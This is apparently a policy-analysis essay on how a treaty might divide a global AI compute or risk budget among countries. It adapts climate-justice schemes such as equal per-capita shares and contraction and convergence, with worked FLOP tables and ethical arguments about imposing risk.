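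| Part of each developer's risk due to a shared flaw | Total risk | Fall in the total if one developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1 points |
| Half | 0.55% | 0.05 points |
| All | 0.1% | 0 |

If the last row were true and the ten developers were in ten countries, entitlements of 0.1 percent each would add up to the whole budget, but the world would run only a tenth of the permitted risk. A country that closed its laboratory would bear the whole loss without making anyone safer. By contrast, a country that emits a tonne less carbon always lowers total emissions by a tonne. *Planetary Contamination II*, on Soviet and American practice, made the related complaint that strict rules for Mars could greatly increase the cost of one country's missions without much reducing the chance of contamination, if another country's missions accounted for most of the total risk.

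The choice of baseline is another problem. Criminals attacked computer networks before AI, so Koessler et al. would count only the increase in risk that AI causes. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' systems. If it does, the second company to release a dangerous model adds almost no risk, and each company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others'. If the budget were divided among countries, the first to release such a model would use up its share, while those that followed would use almost none of theirs.

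The risk allowed under a yearly budget also accumulates. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 9.6 percent in ten years and 63 percent in a century. A carbon budget avoids this because it covers all future emissions. Negotiators could likewise set a single risk limit for all time, but then present generations could use it up and leave nothing for later ones.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

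Nobody can measure Nigeria's 0.03 percent, so negotiators would probably want to convert risk into compute, as climate negotiators convert degrees of warming into tonnes of emissions. Koessler and her co-authors call training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk. A model's capabilities track its risk better, but they don't account for safeguards, how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled those people are, or how well society can defend itself.

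*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a hypothetical example. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, its developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. If two developers trained identical models with the same amount of compute, the one with worse security would impose more risk.

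The conversion also depends on how risk grows with the size of a run. Suppose one run of 10²⁷ FLOP imposes a 1 percent risk. If risk is proportional to compute, ten independent runs of 10²⁶ FLOP impose about 1 percent together. If it rises with the square of compute, each smaller run imposes 0.01 percent and all ten impose 0.1 percent. If it rises with the square root, each imposes 0.32 percent and the ten impose 3.1 percent. Nobody knows which curve is closest, or whether risk stays near zero until a model gains some dangerous skill and then jumps. Unless risk is proportional to compute, dividing the same compute among more countries changes the total risk, even without a race between them.

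### Who runs the system

The risk from an AI system, unlike the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide, depends on how carefully its developer tests it, who can steal it and who may use it.

NASA faced a version of this problem with its share of the Mars limit. Landers were more likely than orbiters to contaminate the planet, and Hall explains that the allocation method generally favoured orbiters and flybys. These could often meet their limits with reliable guidance systems, whereas landers needed expensive decontamination. An AI treaty could similarly use risk-weighted permits, so that a careless developer used up more of its allowance for each FLOP. But someone would have to grade the developers, and rivals would have to agree on the grades even though they could greatly change how much computation each was allowed. If inspectors judged Chinese laboratories twice as dangerous per FLOP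 as American ones, an equal entitlement to risk would let China perform half as much computation as the United States.

The harm also depends on how vulnerable the victims are. A model used for hacking does more damage in a country whose hospitals run old software, even if the model's developer is in another country. Governments would have to decide whether to count that extra risk against the developer's country or the country that failed to protect its hospitals.

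### Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

Even a perfectly measured risk budget would permit some people to endanger others. If governments divided the 1 percent equally per person, Nigeria would get the right to impose 0.03 percent, but every Nigerian would still face the full 1 percent, the same as an engineer in San Francisco. If Nigeria has no large AI developers, its people would bear a risk they did not choose and may gain little from the systems that cause it.

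A utilitarian would add up everyone's expected gains and losses and allow the activity if the gains were larger. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* objects that, under this method, a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. Profits for people in California could therefore justify a risk of death for people in Lagos. The method also makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for one's own benefit and exposing someone else to it for the same benefit.

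Philosophers who reject this result often say that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. The standard objection is the problem of paralysis. Driving, flying and most other ordinary activities impose some risk on others, so an absolute right would forbid nearly everything. Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm still violates someone's rights. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two answers. Rights might protect people only from risks above some threshold, or every infringement might create a duty to compensate. The article finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless someone gives an adequate account of the threshold.

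For AI, a threshold for each act would not be enough even if philosophers agreed on one. If the threshold were 0.2 percent, ten developers who each imposed an independent 0.1 percent risk would respect everybody's rights but together expose everybody to a risk of almost 1 percent, which is a good reason to limit the total. Endörfer argues that prohibition is often too burdensome to defend, and that compensating people for the harms of highly beneficial activities makes a compromise possible. Compensation suits a cyberattack on a bank much better than a catastrophe that killed most people, after which there might be nobody left to pay or collect. For extinction, payment would have to come in advance.

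In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) looks for principles that take account of the rights of both those who impose risks and those exposed to them. Among drivers, these rights roughly balance, because each driver endangers the others and all of them use the roads. This balance does not exist between a country with frontier laboratories and one without.

Contractualists, who ask whether one could justify an act to each person it affects, disagree about whether to ask this before or after the outcome is known. Before the outcome is known, a developer might tell people that better medicine is worth a 0.1 percent risk of disaster. Someone who expects to get the medicine could accept that, but someone in a village without a clinic could reasonably refuse. After a disaster, the developer would have to justify the decision to the people it had harmed, which is far harder. *The Luckless and the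 Doomed* (2018) defends this later standpoint as viable and tries to answer the objection that it seems to forbid many valuable activities.

Supporters of AI development can reply that delay also costs lives if AI would have found cures, and that people with few doctors may gain the most from cheap medical advice. They can add that governments routinely accept risks on behalf of their citizens, as when they license nuclear plants. The strength of these replies depends on the terms of the agreement. A cure helps Nigerians only if it reaches them, and Nigeria's government can consent only to a treaty in which it has a say. Plan A would give it almost no say.

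The objection from consent mainly supports a smaller budget, or payment to the people exposed to the risk. Someone who rejects a 1 percent risk gains little if their country receives the right to impose 0.03 percentage points of it. If Nigeria refused to use its share, the risk would fall only to 0.97 percent. The case for equal shares needs a further premise, such as that the amount of AI activity the world can safely bear belongs to everyone in common.

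## Equal shares per person

Under the equal per capita scheme, everyone alive has the same entitlement, and a country receives its residents' entitlements added together. If *B* is the world budget, *P* the world's population and *P*ᵢ the population of one country, that country's entitlement is

*E*ᵢ = *B* × *P*ᵢ / *P*

A country's income, past use and technical skill don't affect its share. The scheme also needs no business-as-usual baseline, so no government gains by exaggerating its plans. Governments have to agree only on the budget and the population figures.

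### The worked case

Dividing the example budget of 10²⁷ FLOP a year equally among about 8.2 billion people gives each person 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 at peak speed performs in about two minutes. The table compares equal shares with the grandfathered shares from the earlier table, using the same rounded inputs and placeholders for India and Nigeria. All the figures are our own arithmetic.

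| | Equal share per person (FLOP) | Share at present compute (FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | Falls by 95% |
| China | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 times as much |
| India | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁵ (assumed) | 18 times as much |
| European Union | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 times as much |
| Nigeria | 3 × 10²⁵ | 0 (assumed) | Starts from nothing |
| All others | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 times as much |

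If the budget were divided in proportion to countries' current compute instead of equally per person, each American would get almost 40 minutes of H100 time a year, each person in China 36 seconds, and each Indian about seven seconds.

The United States has about nineteen times its equal share of compute, but its excess in greenhouse gas emissions is much smaller. Peter Singer, a moral philosopher, estimates in an essay for BBVA OpenMind that the United States, Canada and Australia emit about five times their equal share, and European nations more than twice theirs. European governments would therefore have to cut emissions deeply under equal shares, though they would not have to cut compute deeply.

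### The commons argument

Campaigners usually defend equal shares with an argument about common property:

1. Nobody made the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases.
2. That capacity is limited, so whatever one person uses is unavailable to others.
3. Nobody has a better claim than anyone else to a limited resource that nobody made.
4. Each person therefore has an equal claim to it.

The best-known early version came from two Indian environmentalists, Agarwal and Narain. *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991) attacked a report by the World Resources Institute, a Washington research group, that ranked India as the fifth-largest contributor to global warming. The institute estimated that the world emitted 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and that oceans, plants and soils absorbed 17,500 million, leaving the rest to accumulate in the air. It assigned each country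 a share of this accumulation equal to its share of total emissions.

Agarwal and Narain pointed out that this method in effect divides up the absorbed gas as well, and gives most of it to the biggest polluters. It credited the United States with 2,519 million tonnes of natural absorption and India with 604 million, although India had 3.4 times as many people. They divided the absorbed amount by population instead, which by our calculation gives the United States about 830 million tonnes and India about 2,830 million. They then passed the unused shares of low emitters to the countries that had exceeded theirs, and counted only the emissions above each country's share. With the same emissions data, and counting all greenhouse gases, India's contribution to the build-up fell from 230 million tonnes of carbon equivalent to 0.7 million, and America's rose from 1,000 million to 1,532 million.

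The Centre for Science and Environment, the Delhi group that published the pamphlet, argues that fairness requires equal shares because the atmospheric space people need for economic growth is held in common but limited.

Singer's *One World* (2002) illustrates the limit with a village where everyone puts their waste down a giant sink. While the sink drains freely, nobody has reason to care who uses it most. Once it backs up, the heavy users can no longer claim that they leave enough for everyone else, and the village needs a rule for sharing it.

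In his BBVA OpenMind essay, Singer proposes dividing emissions equally per person, as most people would divide a cake. If eight people would each enjoy a quarter of the cake, each should get an eighth. He considers this generous to rich countries because it does not count their past emissions against them. Equal compute shares would be generous in the same way, since American laboratories would keep the models they had already trained.

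### Who made the compute?

The premise that nobody made or paid for the resource holds for the atmosphere but not for compute. Nvidia designs the H100, a company in Taiwan manufactures it, and the buyers pay for the chips, the buildings and the power supply. If governments took the chips and shared them out by population, the owners could object that they had paid for them, and manufacturers would have less reason to make more.

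Singer (2006) argued in *Ethics and Climate Change* that industrialised countries should be cutting emissions much more on any plausible principle of distribution. The choice of principle matters more for compute, because under at least one plausible principle, that people may keep what they have made or bought, the present leaders owe nobody a share of their chips.

But people also make and own coal-fired power stations, and Agarwal and Narain proposed dividing only the right to emit. A compute treaty could likewise leave chips with their owners and divide the permission to run them. This is a good reply, but it changes what the commons is. Permission to run a chip is scarce only because governments have decided that too much computation is dangerous, so the commons would have to be the amount of danger the world can bear.

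People may have some claim to a share in AI because they wrote the text used to train it, but training on a text does not use it up. A Nigerian novelist whose books were used to train a model might deserve payment, but it is hard to see why she would deserve an allocation of FLOP.

### A commons of danger

Recast this way, the argument starts from the premise that the world can safely bear only a limited amount of AI risk. Nobody created that margin of safety, and each developer who uses some of it leaves less for the others. No country has a better claim to it than any other, so each person has an equal claim.

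Agarwal and Narain's treatment of CFCs, industrial gases that also damage the ozone layer, is a problem for this version. On their account, natural processes absorb carbon dioxide and methane but not CFCs, so they gave no country a share of CFCs and proposed that no country be allowed to make them. AI danger looks more like CFCs than carbon dioxide, because no natural process removes a 0.03 percent chance of catastrophe from the world each year. If every unit of danger does harm, then by the same reasoning every country's entitlement is zero.

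One answer is that some AI activity, such as work with small models, is practically harmless, just as some emissions are. But the safety of small models only supports a run ceiling. To support a divided budget, a defender has to show that many individually acceptable runs become unacceptable in total. That could be true if their risks are independent, but it is much less likely if they all depend on the same flaw.

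Another difficulty is that governments and companies built part of the safety margin when they secured computer networks and opened vaccine factories. In climate policy, Agarwal and Narain treated the ocean as the common heritage of humankind but would ideally have credited each nation with the carbon that its own forests and soils absorbed. Some philosophers have since argued that the forests' capacity should be common too. If the United States spent heavily on defences that let the world run more AI safely, it could claim the extra margin as Brazil might claim the capacity of the Amazon. A supporter of equal shares could accept this and divide only the margin that existed before anyone built defences, but nobody knows how large that was.

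A third problem is that governments choose the limit. The oceans' capacity to absorb carbon doesn't depend on a treaty, whereas governments could set a risk budget at 0.1 percent as easily as 1 percent. Carbon budgets are also partly a choice, though, since they depend on the temperature limit and probability that governments select. And if permits exist only because countries agree to restrain themselves, one can argue that they belong jointly to the countries whose restraint makes them valuable. That argument doesn't require a natural commons, but it may not lead to equal shares, because the United States would give up far more computation than any other country and could ask for a larger share in return.

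The remaining argument is mainly an objection to grandfathering. If nobody made the margin, using most of it in 2026 gives a country no right to use most of it in 2036, but equal shares need a further argument.

### From common ownership to equal ownership

The same gap exists in climate ethics. In *Common atmospheric ownership and equal emissions entitlements*, Moellendorf (2011) identifies common ownership of the atmosphere as the philosophical basis for some environmental organisations' claims to equal emission rights. Climate-policy researcher Richard Starkey examined such arguments the same year and found that calling the atmosphere a commons is not enough to justify equal shares.

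People can own something in common in more than one way. *Immigration and Equal Ownership of the Earth* (Oberman, 2017) distinguishes two models. Under Equal Division, each person has an equal share of the value of the world's natural resources. Under Common Ownership, everyone may use the resources and nobody may exclude anyone else. A village pasture can work under Common Ownership, with a farmer who has forty cows using more grass than a neighbour who has two. If the safety margin is like the pasture, the United States wrongs nobody by using more of it, so long as others can still use it. Once the margin is nearly exhausted, countries need to ration it, but they could do so by need, by lottery or by taking turns rather than in equal shares.

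Defenders of equal shares have a better argument in Singer's example of eight people dividing a cake, because it does not depend on who owns the cake. Equal division is a sensible default when nobody can point to a relevant difference between the claimants, and Singer stipulates that all eight would enjoy the same amount and that none of them baked the cake. With AI, some claimants built the technology and others have no way to use their share, so a defender has to argue that these differences should not count.

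People can have equal claims to a resource without receiving equal quantities of it. *Natural Resources: The Demands of Equality* refers to a familiar view on which everyone has an equal claim to the benefits that flow from the world's resources. The article notes that it would be odd to hand out equal portions of the resources by weight or volume. Giving each person an equal number of FLOP could be just as odd, since a laboratory with better algorithms produces more with the same FLOP.

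According to an essay published by the University of Bristol's *Sharing the world's natural resources*, the atmosphere is not the only thing that absorbs emissions, so fair emissions shares depend on how the world should share natural resources generally, including Iceland's geothermal energy and Britain's tides. The political theorist Simon Caney objects more broadly that it is arbitrary to equalise one good while leaving all others unequal.

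### Posner's objections

The American legal scholars Posner and Sunstein (2009) also argue against equal shares in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* They think an allocation should balance human welfare, fairness and the chance that governments will accept it, and they conclude that equal shares do this poorly. Eric Posner developed the case further with David Weisbach in *Climate Change Justice* (2010).

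Critics also argue that equal shares are a clumsy way to help the poor. A treaty would give permits to governments, so a poor family in Mississippi would live in a country that loses, while a billionaire in Mumbai would live in one that gains. China would receive as much per person as Ethiopia, although it is much richer. The rule can even work against a poor country. In Agarwal and Narain's tables, Laos, then one of the poorest countries in the world, had net emissions of 19 tonnes of carbon equivalent per person, three times the American figure, because of estimates of forest clearance that the pamphlet itself treated as unreliable. Their list of countries that would pay for excess emissions includes only industrialised and oil-rich states, but equal shares give no reason to exempt a country like Laos.

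For AI, poverty and low use go together more closely, since few poor countries have many chips. The exceptions would be poor countries that host foreign data centres. Mongolia's 3.5 million people would be entitled to about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP a year, which fourteen H100s could use up. In Plan A, Mongolia hosts the new American data centres, so a treaty that counted computation against the country where it happens would put Mongolia among the countries furthest over their share.

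Defenders of equal shares can reply that the shares express an equal right, and that governments have better tools for relieving poverty. The treaty could also require that individuals receive the value of their shares directly, which would reach a poor family in Mississippi as well as one in Bihar.

Posner and Weisbach also object that entitlements based on population reward governments for population growth. In the worked case, if an H100 rents for $3 an hour, an extra resident brings in computation worth only ten cents a year. Even if the cap made the permit a thousand times more valuable than the chip time, an extra $100 a year would persuade few governments to encourage larger families. A government would find it much easier to overstate its population, especially if it had not held a census for many years.

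Negotiators could remove both temptations by fixing population shares at a past date, but the choice of date would affect how much countries receive. In Agarwal and Narain's figures for 1990, China had 21.5 percent of the world's people, India 16.2 percent and the United States 4.7 percent. With those shares, China would receive 2.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10²⁶, while India's entitlement would fall by a tenth. Fast-growing African countries would lose the most, because many of their people were not yet born in 1990.

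The strongest objection is that rich countries would refuse to join. Posner and Sunstein warn that insisting on equal shares might make a climate treaty impossible. Agarwal and Narain estimated that the United States would owe $6.3 billion a year for other countries' unused quotas and $38.3 billion in fines for the rest of its excess emissions. By our arithmetic, the total was about three-quarters of one percent of American national output at the time. No American government has come close to accepting such terms.

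Equal shares per person are a larger demand for AI than for climate, and the countries demanding them have less leverage. A climate treaty that leaves out India fails if India's emissions keep growing, so India can ask for something in return for joining. But the United States and China could carry out Plan A without the other countries. China would gain from equal shares, so it has a reason to propose them, but the United States could reject them and offer China parity instead.

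A defender of equal shares can concede that governments will not sign such a scheme and still argue that it is fair. Equal shares could still serve as the standard for judging a compromise, or as the rule for dividing revenue from permits. The United States could also keep much of its computation by buying unused shares. Agarwal and Narain included such trade in their plan from the start.

### Unequal need

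People with equal entitlements may need different amounts. In climate policy the usual example is heating, since a Canadian needs more fuel than a Kenyan to keep warm. A similar problem would arise for AI if the budget covered inference. Many models split Hindi or Burmese text into more tokens than the same text in English, so a Hindi speaker may need more compute to get the same answer.

The compute needed for training depends less on the number of people. Estonian has about a hundredth as many speakers as a big language, but teaching a model to handle it well takes more than a hundredth of the compute. Estonia's entitlement of about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP a year is what five H100s could perform, far less than a frontier training run requires.

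In *Back to Basics*, Agarwal defended equal shares partly as an answer to unequal need. He thought emissions from a peasant's survival deserved more protection than those from a New Yorker's luxuries, but nobody could label every tonne, so he favored the simpler rule of giving everyone the same number of tonnes. The case for this shortcut is stronger for compute, because a count of operations does not show whether they were used for cancer research or advertising.

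### Equal shares per state

Negotiators could also give every state an equal share, just as each member of the United Nations General Assembly has one vote. Dividing the budget in the worked example among the UN's 193 members gives each about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. India's share would be 35 times smaller than under equal shares per person. The EU's 27 members would together receive 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice their share by population.

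The American AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 did something similar for most of the countries whose chip purchases it capped. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) counted it among the Biden administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policymaking. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and the rule was not intended to give importing countries fair shares.

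The cap for a typical country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Since the cap did not depend on population, small countries were allowed much more compute per person than large ones. The table shows our calculations for five countries that had this cap.

| | Population | People per H100 at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.4 million | 27 |
| Switzerland | 9 million | 180 |
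| Poland | 37 million | 740 |
| Nigeria | 235 million | 4,700 |
| India | 1.46 billion | 29,000 |

Switzerland could import about 160 times as many chips per person as India. If the two countries had pooled their caps and divided the combined 100,000 chips by population, Switzerland would have received about 600.

These were default limits on imports, and a country's companies could exceed them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a guide from the agency that wrote the rule, a company that obtained special authorisation received its own allocation, which did not count against the host country's. An authorised American cloud company could therefore have built a large data centre in India without using any of India's 50,000 chips. India would have hosted the chips without owning them. The Trump administration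 announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to start complying with most of it.

Legislatures that represent both states and people often compromise between equality of states and equality of people. In the European Parliament, Malta has six seats and Germany 96, so a Maltese voter has about nine times the representation of a German one. A compute treaty could similarly set aside part of the budget for equal national minimums. If it divided a tenth of the budget in the worked example equally among the 193 states and the rest by population, Estonia would receive about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, four times its share by population alone, and India's share would fall by just under a tenth.

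## Contraction and convergence

Contraction and convergence gives countries years to move to equal shares per person. Equal shares from the day a treaty took effect would cut the American allocation by 95 percent. Aubrey Meyer, a musician who co-founded the Global Commons Institute in 1990, campaigned for the gradual approach over the following decades.

*Contraction & Convergence* (Meyer, 2001), a briefing for a British government energy review, describes a way to divide carbon dioxide emissions among countries. Governments agree on the highest concentration of carbon dioxide they will accept in the atmosphere and calculate how much the world can emit each year to stay below it. This yearly total shrinks over time (contraction). Each country's share starts close to its present emissions and moves to the same amount per inhabitant by an agreed date (convergence). Countries can buy and sell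 their shares throughout.

The scheme leaves negotiators to choose the convergence date. Meyer's charts pair a target of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide with convergence by 2020, 450 with 2030 and 550 with 2040. One of his appendices delays convergence until 2100.

Negotiators can also choose a population cut-off date, after which a country's population growth no longer increases its share. Meyer added this option to answer the charge that the scheme rewards population growth. According to *Convergence formula*, the notes to an interactive climate model, entitlements per person drift apart again after the cut-off, because a country with a growing population must divide a fixed share among more people. If Nigeria's population grew by 2 percent a year and the world's by 0.8 percent, each Nigerian's entitlement would be 11 percent below the world average ten years after the cut-off (our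 calculation).

### The formulas

Let *s*ₜ be a country's share of the world total in year *t*, and *p* its share of world population. Wittmann and Wolfsteiner (2023), in *Distribution of a Global CO2 Budget*, give the Institute's rule, which in terms of shares is

*s*ₜ = (1 − *w*ₜ) × *s*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ × *p*

Each year's share is a mixture of last year's share and the population share, and *w*ₜ is the weight on population. In the Institute's exponential version,

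*w*ₜ = exp(−*a* × (1 − *t*/*T*))

where *T* is the number of years until convergence and *a* determines how much of the change comes late. Meyer thought *a* = 4 gave an even balance. On a ten-year path, the weight on population is then under 3 percent in the first year, 14 percent in the fifth and 100 percent in the tenth.

A simpler rule moves the share in a straight line:

*s*ₜ = *s*₀ + (*t*/*T*) × (*p* − *s*₀)

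The Institute also considered a linear weight, *w*ₜ = *t*/*T*, in its formula. The cuts compound because the weight applies to the previous year's share, which has already fallen, so the path is not a straight line. The table shows our calculation of the American share under each rule on a ten-year path from 75 percent to 4 percent.

| Year | Straight line | Institute's formula, exponential weight | Institute's formula, linear weight |
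|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 54% | 66% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 53% | 15% |
| 8 | 18% | 19% | 4% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If the world budget stays at 10²⁷ FLOP a year, the United States receives 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the straight-line path over the ten years before convergence, 5.0 × 10²⁷ with the exponential weight, and 3.0 × 10²⁷ with the linear weight. All three paths have the same start, end and convergence date, so a government that settled only those terms could still receive much less compute under one formula than another.

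### What the convergence date is worth

Under straight-line convergence, China would receive about 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in those ten years, India 8.7 × 10²⁶ and Nigeria 1.4 × 10²⁶. The United States would therefore receive more than four times as much as China before the two countries reached the equal shares required by the treaty.

The next table compares convergence dates over the same twenty years. We again use straight-line paths, a constant budget and the report's placeholder shares for India and Nigeria. The figures are our own, in units of 10²⁷ FLOP, and each column adds up to 20 apart from rounding.

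| | Convergence after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| China | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| India | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| European Union | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nigeria | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| All others | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.5 |

Equal per capita shares from the start would give the United States about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the twenty years. Each year that convergence is delayed would add another 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost nine times its final yearly entitlement. The convergence date makes little difference to the European Union's total.

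A shrinking budget makes delay even more valuable to present users, because they hold their largest shares in the early years, when the budget is also largest. If the world budget fell by a fifth each year, the US share of the ten-year total would rise from 43 percent to 55 percent.

### Support and criticism in climate policy

The scheme came up at the end of the Kyoto negotiations in December 1997. Meyer (2008), in *Cambridge Programme for Industry*, reproduces an exchange in which the Africa Group supported an Indian amendment on entitlements and the American delegate called such proposals "elements for the future". Earlier that year, the US Senate had opposed any treaty that bound rich countries without setting commitments for developing ones. Meyer argued that his scheme met this demand because every country would have a quota from the start.

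An extract from Australia's Garnaut Climate Change Review, *C&C in Garnaut Report*, records that India promoted the per capita approach and that official advisory bodies in Germany and Britain discussed it favourably. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had advised the government to seek an agreement based on this approach. Meyer complained that Tony Blair quoted the commission's figure of a 60 percent cut by 2050 but left out the international agreement it depended on.

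The Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & Convergence*, a later pamphlet with the same title as the briefing, collects endorsements. Joke Waller-Hunter, who ran the UN climate secretariat, said that meeting the climate convention's goal inevitably required contraction and convergence. Adair Turner, who chaired the British government's climate committee, told Parliament in 2009 that any fair and workable deal he could imagine would reach roughly equal emission rights per person by mid-century. Angela Merkel expected that emissions per person in emerging economies would eventually meet those of industrialised countries.

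An advocate selected these statements, and they mostly support eventual convergence. Merkel's statement is compatible with convergence in 2030 or 2080, although the date determines who gets most of the budget until then.

Critics object that the scheme rewards past use. The pamphlet itself reprints a United Nations summary that describes the plan as combining equal rights with grandfathering. If the convergence date is 2050, as in a comparison of schemes published by Climate Action Network (2021), heavy emitters keep their advantage for decades.

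The scheme also does not require rich countries to make up for what they emitted before it began. A Chinese proposal, which the World Bank summarised in 2009, did count past emissions. It gave every person the same yearly amount from 1900 to 2050, and on that basis developed countries had overdrawn by about 460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is nearly as much as the IPCC's 2021 budget of 500 billion tonnes for the whole world.

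Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, replied in the same pamphlet that countries could answer the historical complaint by converging faster than they contract. Faster convergence does move entitlements to poorer countries sooner, but even immediate convergence would only stop rich countries from adding to their excess and would not compensate for the 460 billion tonnes.

Höhne, den Elzen and Weiss (2006), in *Common but differentiated convergence (CDC)*, proposed a variant that gives developing countries more time. Industrialised countries immediately start reducing their emissions per person towards a common low level. Each developing country converges to the same level over an equally long period, which starts only when its emissions per person exceed the world average by a set percentage. Until then it may accept a voluntary target, with a reward for meeting it and no penalty for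 missing it. Höhne and his co-authors calculated that the world could stabilise greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million of CO2 equivalent if countries joined at about the world average and converged on about 3 tonnes per person within 40 years.

The delay addresses the complaint that fast-growing developing countries would otherwise have to follow the same path as countries that industrialised a century earlier. It also avoids giving the least developed countries allowances beyond their needs.

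Applied to compute, this variant would bind almost no country except the United States. On the worked figures, China uses about 0.3 times the world average per person and the European Union about 0.9 times, so both would start below the threshold and could carry on with their plans, as could India and Nigeria. China could more than triple its use before it had to converge. In Wittmann and Wolfsteiner's version of the rule, countries above the threshold share whatever the others leave, so every additional operation in China would reduce the allocations of the United States and a few small, rich states. The variant also depends on business-as-usual forecasts, which countries would be tempted to exaggerate.

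### A total that grows

Under contraction and convergence, global carbon emissions shrink, but Plan A would let compute production grow up to fourfold a year. If total compute grew at that rate, it would be about a million times larger after ten years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, mention a tighter limit of one doubling a year, which would still allow a thousandfold increase in a decade.

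Convergence does not require contraction, and on paper it is much less painful without it. If the global budget quadrupled every year and the American share fell in a straight line from 75 percent to 4 percent over ten years, the American entitlement would still rise about 56,000-fold, and no laboratory would have to switch off any chips. But because most of the compute would come in the last few years, when the American share was lowest, the United States would receive only 13 percent of the ten-year total, compared with 43 percent under a constant budget.

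The effect is even clearer under another convergence rule, the Regensburg Formula. Wittmann and Wolfsteiner describe it as dividing each change in the world total among countries in fixed proportions. In climate policy, the formula divides reductions. If the total grows instead, every country keeps what it has and the growth is divided almost exactly by population. If the United States started with 75 percent of the total and received 4 percent of all growth, and the total quadrupled each year, its share would fall to 22 percent after one year, 8 percent after two and 5 percent after three. China would overtake it in the second year.

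An American negotiator who cared only about having enough compute could accept that, but one who wanted to stay ahead of China could not, because this rule would end the American lead within two years. The straight line would preserve it into the ninth year.

A treaty strict enough to prevent dangerous training might instead require contraction, though probably a sudden one. Existing chips can perform far more than the illustrative budget of 10²⁷ FLOP a year, so the world would have to make most of its cuts on the first day and more as algorithms improved.

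The usual defence of a slow transition is weaker for a sudden cut in AI training. Ross Garnaut, the economist who led the Australian review, defended gradual convergence because adjustment takes time. People live in houses with gas boilers and buy electricity from power stations built to last forty years. By contrast, if a laboratory cancels its next training run, its finished models still work and its customers lose nothing they already had. The owners of the idle chips would lose money and could reasonably ask for compensation, but a cash payment could meet that claim without giving the United States most of the training budget for ten years. The case for gradual change is stronger for inference, because hospitals and businesses may rely on a model that is already running.

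### Shares that arrive too late

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2040 will warm the planet about as much as a tonne emitted today, and the fuel that produces it will be about as useful. A country that must wait until 2040 for an equal carbon share loses the use of that share in the meantime, but the share will still be valuable when it comes.

This may not be true of compute. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to arrive in 2030 if there is no deal. If a treaty started in 2027 and shares moved in a straight line to equality in 2040, the United States would receive 70 percent of the world's training budget over the first three years and India 2 percent. In 2030, the American share would still be 59 percent and India's 5 percent. If an American company then built a system that gave its owners a lasting military or economic lead, India's 18 percent share in 2040 would come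 ten years too late to affect the outcome.

The argument depends on one generation of systems settling the matter. If AI keeps improving and many countries can use it, compute might be more valuable later than it is now. A 2024 estimate put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year. At that rate, one operation in 2040 would do the work of more than a million in 2027. A poor country that wanted AI doctors and tutors might therefore gain far more from a large share in 2040 than from one now. For a country worried about being dominated, its share relative to other countries' shares matters while the leading systems are being built. How strong the timing objection is therefore depends on both forecasts of AI progress and what a government wants compute for.

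Negotiators could bring the convergence date forward, as Pachauri suggested for carbon. A three-year path would cut the American share by nearly 24 percentage points a year, leaving little of the gradual transition that was supposed to make the scheme acceptable.

A treaty could also tie convergence to the limit on capability. In Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox, AI progress pauses in the mid-2030s at systems that outperform top human experts, and the pause can last indefinitely if nobody knows how to make stronger systems safe. The treaty could forbid anyone from going further until shares were equal. If the pause held, countries with little compute would receive their shares before the decisive systems arrived. But the United States would control most of the compute in the meantime and could decide to leave the treaty rather than complete the convergence. A promise of equal carbon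 shares in 2040 is also hard to enforce, but the country making it does not gain the same power to break it before then.

### The search for a point of agreement

Peter McCluskey, a blogger who largely endorses Plan A, argued in 2026 that its caps on robots would be the hardest part to negotiate. He could find no Schelling point, meaning an obvious outcome that both the United States and China would settle on. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, so China would have reason to resist it. A cap based on each country's numbers at signing would preserve that lead, and the United States would object. McCluskey also expected disputes over what counts as a robot. He suggested leaving the robot cap out of the main deal for a year or two so that arguing over it would not delay the rest.

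For compute the two governments would swap sides, with the United States defending allocation by present holdings and China defending allocation by population. Contraction and convergence is a compromise that starts with the American rule and ends with the Chinese one. The governments would then have to choose a date and a formula instead of a principle, and no date is an obvious choice. Moving convergence from ten years to twenty would give the United States another 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP over two decades, more than three and a half years of the entire world's budget.

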